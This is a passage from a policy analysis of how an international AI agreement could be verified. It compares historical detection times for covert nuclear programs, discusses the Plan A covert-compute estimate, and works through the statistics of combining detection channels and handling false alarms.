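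| Scher and colleagues | Sales and supply records very useful down to 100 chips and below | Whistleblowers very useful at any size, interviews somewhat useful | Satellites very useful from 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 |

Aaron Scher helped write both the 2024 report and the draft agreement, so their different assessments of satellites probably reflect different tasks more than different evidence. Monitoring factories cannot find chips that have already been sold. The draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, so governments would have to find the existing ones. Governments would be expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, and the rest within two years. That seems optimistic even if they prepared in advance. Even with South Africa's cooperation,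 the IAEA took until 1995 to verify that the country's 1991 nuclear declaration was correct.

The two sources disagree more about insiders. The draft assumes that states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, and that people who shared this fear would report violations. Baker and colleagues reply, in effect, that whether insiders report violations depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The nuclear and biological cases support their caution, since insiders often came forward only years after a program began.

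Baker and colleagues are less cautious about the layers as a whole, writing that any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. They acknowledge, though, that states could probably get around the chip-based layers until the technology improves. No single channel verified compliance on its own in the nuclear cases.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these three. They found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Yet they expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as violations come to require less computing.

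### What monitoring would expose

Closer monitoring also exposes more secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs. To check a run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, which sites support military work, and how a leading company trains its models.

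Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make agreement harder to reach. An inspected state that fears spying will hand over less information, so the other side will be less certain and inclined to demand more. AI tools that detect violations more reliably can also extract more secrets from the same records. He wants monitoring systems that report only whether a state is complying, and that let the state check what information has left its sites. Researchers have recently measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he notes that their results do not show a whole inspection system would be safe against a hostile government.

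His objection applies mainly to inspections of declared sites. Satellites need no permission, and a whistleblower can report a hidden cluster without the country opening its other data centers to foreigners. But neither can routinely establish what a declared cluster is computing, the information states will most want to protect.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly exempt small-scale research, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of chips for months.

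## How likely detection is: statistics and models

Outsiders usually took years to confirm that a hidden program existed. The table gives the dates for twelve state programs and the channel behind each stage.

| Program | Start | First lead | Confirmation | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | October 1957 | 1958, spy plane photographs and an Israeli official's remark | December 1960, tips and photographs from the ground | December 1960, press |
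| Soviet biological weapons (expanded program) | End of 1971 | October 1979, émigrés | October 1989, defector | 1992, Russia's president |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | 1977, Soviet satellite | March 1993, government | March 1993, government |
| Iraq's calutrons | Late 1981 | May 1991, defector | June-July 1991, inspectors' photographs and Iraq's declaration | June-July 1991, press |
| South Korea's plutonium experiment | 1981-82 | November 1997, swipe samples | October 2003, more samples | September 2004, after South Korea's declaration |
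| Iraq's centrifuges | After August 1987 | By mid-1988, purchases | July 1991, Iraq's declaration to inspectors | By July 1991 |
| North Korea's plutonium | 1989, for separation | Early or mid-1980s, American intelligence on the reactor | 1992, swipe samples | Early 1993, IAEA |
| Libya's centrifuges (revived program) | 1995 | 1999-2000, purchases | October 2003, seized cargo | December 2003, Libya's announcement |
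| North Korea's enrichment | Unknown | By 2002, purchases | November 2010, North Korea's display to a visitor | October 2002, American accusation |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | Before August 2002, probably intelligence services | February 2003, IAEA visit | August 2002, dissidents |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | About 2001, contacts with North Korea | Spring 2007, photographs from inside | April 2008, American briefing |
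| Iran's Fordow plant | By about 2003 | Several years later, intelligence services | October 2009, IAEA visit | September 2009, Western leaders |

For the eleven programs with at least an approximate starting date, the median time from start to first lead is about three years, and from start to confirmation about six. Inspectors supplied only one of the twelve first leads, the South Korean swipe samples, but they helped confirm half of the programs. The Dimona row covers only the reactor because the reprocessing plant beneath the site was not publicly known until 1986. The table omits Taiwan because accounts differ by more than a decade on when the CIA recruited its source there.

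### Why the table gives no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of programs found divided by the number that existed. The table contains only programs that somebody found, so it doesn't show how many existed. The table would look the same whether three other programs or twelve went unnoticed, but the detection rate would be 80 percent (12 of 15) in the first case and 50 percent (12 of 24) in the second.

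The recorded delays are also biased toward quick discoveries, so the six-year median is probably too short. For example, the table cannot yet include a program that began in 2015 and that outsiders will not discover until 2035.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method would work on hidden programs if two channels searched independently. Suppose satellites found six programs, insiders revealed five, and three programs were on both lists. The estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. The two lists together contain eight programs, so two would still be hidden. But intelligence services point their satellites at places that insiders have mentioned, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing programs too low.

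Epoch AI did not know the total number of smuggled chips, so it used detection rates from tax evasion and corporate fraud. Tax authorities can audit people at random to estimate how much evasion they miss, but nobody can search countries at random to make a similar estimate.

### Studies of many programs

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) compiles data on 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012. The search covered the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and the data include a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. The paper codes a plant as covert if construction began without the international community's knowledge, as far as open sources show. Of the 31 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants, 21 (68 percent) built at least one covertly.

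Secrecy was therefore common among countries that could make bomb material, although many of these plants did not violate any treaty. The NPT entered into force only in 1970, 31 years into the period.

The data set records when construction of each plant began and whether it began in secret, but not when outsiders found out, so it cannot show how long the secret plants stayed hidden. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that some plants may still be secret, most likely recent ones. They say the media have a fairly good record of identifying covert plants, but nobody can check that record against plants that are still hidden. Another version of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, gives a different count of known plants, 253.

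Other researchers have studied how accurate American intelligence estimates were. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, reports that the United States overestimated the progress of some nuclear programs and underestimated others. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. The estimates for Libya fit that pattern, but the early ones for the Soviet Union do not. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies had thought 1953 the most probable date, and the general who had run the American bomb project had predicted that it would take 20 years.

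The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores testable assessments country by country and compares explanations for why they improved over time. This is a stricter test than collecting famous failures, but, like the table, it misses programs that were never discovered. An assessment that a country has no weapons program counts as correct if nobody ever finds one, even if one existed.

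Whether a state hides a weapons program depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, summarize the political scientist Vipin Narang's classification of nuclear strategies. "Hedgers" build up nuclear technology under the legal cover of a civilian program and put off deciding whether to make a bomb. "Hiders" work on the bomb in secret, hoping to finish before anyone can stop them. "Sprinters" build it quickly and openly. A state may move from hedging to hiding if it thinks detection has weakened.

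These choices make past cases an even worse guide to the future. Where detection is good, many governments that expect to fail will never try to hide a program. Those that do try will tend to be unusually good at concealment or unusually bad at judging the risk. The success rate of governments that tried to hide programs in the past would therefore not apply to a government that is still deciding whether to try.

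### A model with assumed numbers

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding and detection in nuclear work. They expect AI to help both sides. A state might use it to replace scarce weapons experts, while intelligence agencies might use it to search satellite images and trade records. The model compares the two abilities at time t:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) compares a state's ability to evade detection (P) with the world's ability to detect it (D). A positive index means the state has the advantage. P grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because companies develop the underlying technology for commercial reasons. D rises in steps because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's program in 1991.

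Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. They chose these values, which are not measurements, to reflect a consensus that detection now has a clear advantage, and they say the index is not meant to predict anything.

A small calculation shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose P rises from 20 toward a ceiling of 100:

P(t) = 100 ÷ (1 + 4e^(−rt))

Here t is in years and r is the growth rate. The ceiling and the growth rates below are illustrations, not figures from Allison and Herzog.

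| | Slow growth (r = 0.2) | Fast growth (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion overtakes detection if D stays at 50 | After 6.9 years | After 2.8 years |
| Evasion overtakes detection if D has risen to 70 | After 11.2 years | After 4.5 years |

Nobody knows the real growth rate, r. It may be low, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programs, and governments would then have time to improve detection. Allison and Herzog reply to this objection that AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states probably have people who can work with it. The index also has no natural unit, so even an accurate value would not give the probability that a particular program stays hidden.

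### The Plan A estimate

Another approach is to estimate how large a program could stay hidden. The US National Academies (2005) made a very rough estimate for undeclared nuclear weapons and material. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, made a similar estimate for AI computing.

The estimate is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China, if it started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80 percent interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance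 that the true figure is outside it. The estimate assumes competence on both sides, with China running the diversion and the United States carrying out the plan's policies.

The result depends on how well governments could trace chips. Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A*. Like Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the plan would track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records would lead to many of the others. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare.

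Even a small percentage of the world's chips can be a large number. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median estimate was at one point 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone would detect the project. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 500,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days. A hidden project of this size would quickly exceed even the looser limits that others have proposed for training runs.

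The AI Futures Project is less worried because it cares about how fast the hidden project would progress compared with everyone else. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's authors writes that the hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing that leading companies had before the deal. The commenter gives it around a 10 percent chance of developing AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at more like 50 percent. Alexander argues for that second danger from the history of arms control, in which the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades but the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

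Chip smuggling offers a rough check on the Plan A estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips that prosecutors or journalists have described leaves about 1.7 percent, slightly more than the top of the Plan A interval. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had several years and China had not agreed to inspections, but it suggests that the Plan A estimate relies on governments enforcing the rules better than they have so far.

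The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still very uncertain. It also says that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came late, when AI was already speeding up its own development.

Critics doubt that computing power will remain a good measure of danger. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. The plan tries to slow the discovery of better methods because, unlike chips, they could leak to a hidden project. Another commenter asks what would stop a secret team from rediscovering methods everyone else had agreed not to pursue. One of the plan's authors replies that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that such a breakthrough is hard. Those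 past failures offer some reassurance, but they are weak evidence about research that AI systems might do.

Someone would also have to interpret the evidence. The estimate counts only computing that China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence, so it is little help in estimating how often the United States would have suspicions it could not prove.

### Combining several weak channels

Several weak channels can be fairly strong together. Suppose that satellites, insiders and purchase records each have a 30 percent chance of revealing a hidden project. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

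1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, or about 66 percent

But the same precautions can defeat several detection channels. In the Plan A scenario, China hides its project under a hydroelectric dam. Such a site could have its own power and cooling water, and the dam would hide the building from satellites. If soldiers built and guarded it, fewer people would be likely to talk. A mistaken assumption can also affect how analysts read several channels. Before 1991, analysts who had ruled out calutrons misread both the images of Tarmiya and its power supply.

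Suppose that 40 percent of hidden projects are invisible to every channel, and that each channel has a 50 percent chance of revealing any of the others. Each channel still succeeds 30 percent of the time overall, but together they do worse:

| Number of channels | Chance of detection if they are independent | Chance if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 66 percent | 53 percent |
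| 10 | 97 percent | 60 percent |

With the shared blind spot, no number of similar channels can raise the chance of detection above 60 percent. Searching for longer has the same limit. A 10 percent chance of detection each year adds up to 65 percent over ten years, but only if each year's chance is independent of the others. A site that satellites cannot recognize this year will probably look the same next year.

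### When almost every site is innocent

Adding channels also adds false alarms, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that a country has 500 large industrial sites and that one of them contains a hidden data center. A test flags a real data center 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 2 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 guilty sites and about 10 innocent ones (2 percent of 499), so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is:

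0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.98) = 0.083, or about 8 percent

This calculation assumes that a hidden site exists. If the chance that the country has one is only 10 percent, the chance that any given flagged site is the hidden one falls to about 0.9 percent. A government that treated every flag as proof would nearly always accuse an innocent operator.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose that it is as accurate as the first and that inspectors act only when both tests flag a site. If a hidden site exists, they will suspect an average of 0.2 innocent sites instead of 10, and a site that both tests flag has about an 80 percent chance of being the hidden one. However, the chance of catching the hidden site falls from 90 to 81 percent. If the country has only a 10 percent chance of hiding anything, a site that both tests flag has only a 29 percent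 chance of being a hidden site, so inspectors would still need to visit.

The second test would add much less if it responded to the same features as the first. If a satellite analyst flagged an aluminum smelter for its power lines, a test based on electricity records would flag it too. Records of chip purchases would be a better second test, because a smelter has no reason to buy thousands of AI chips.
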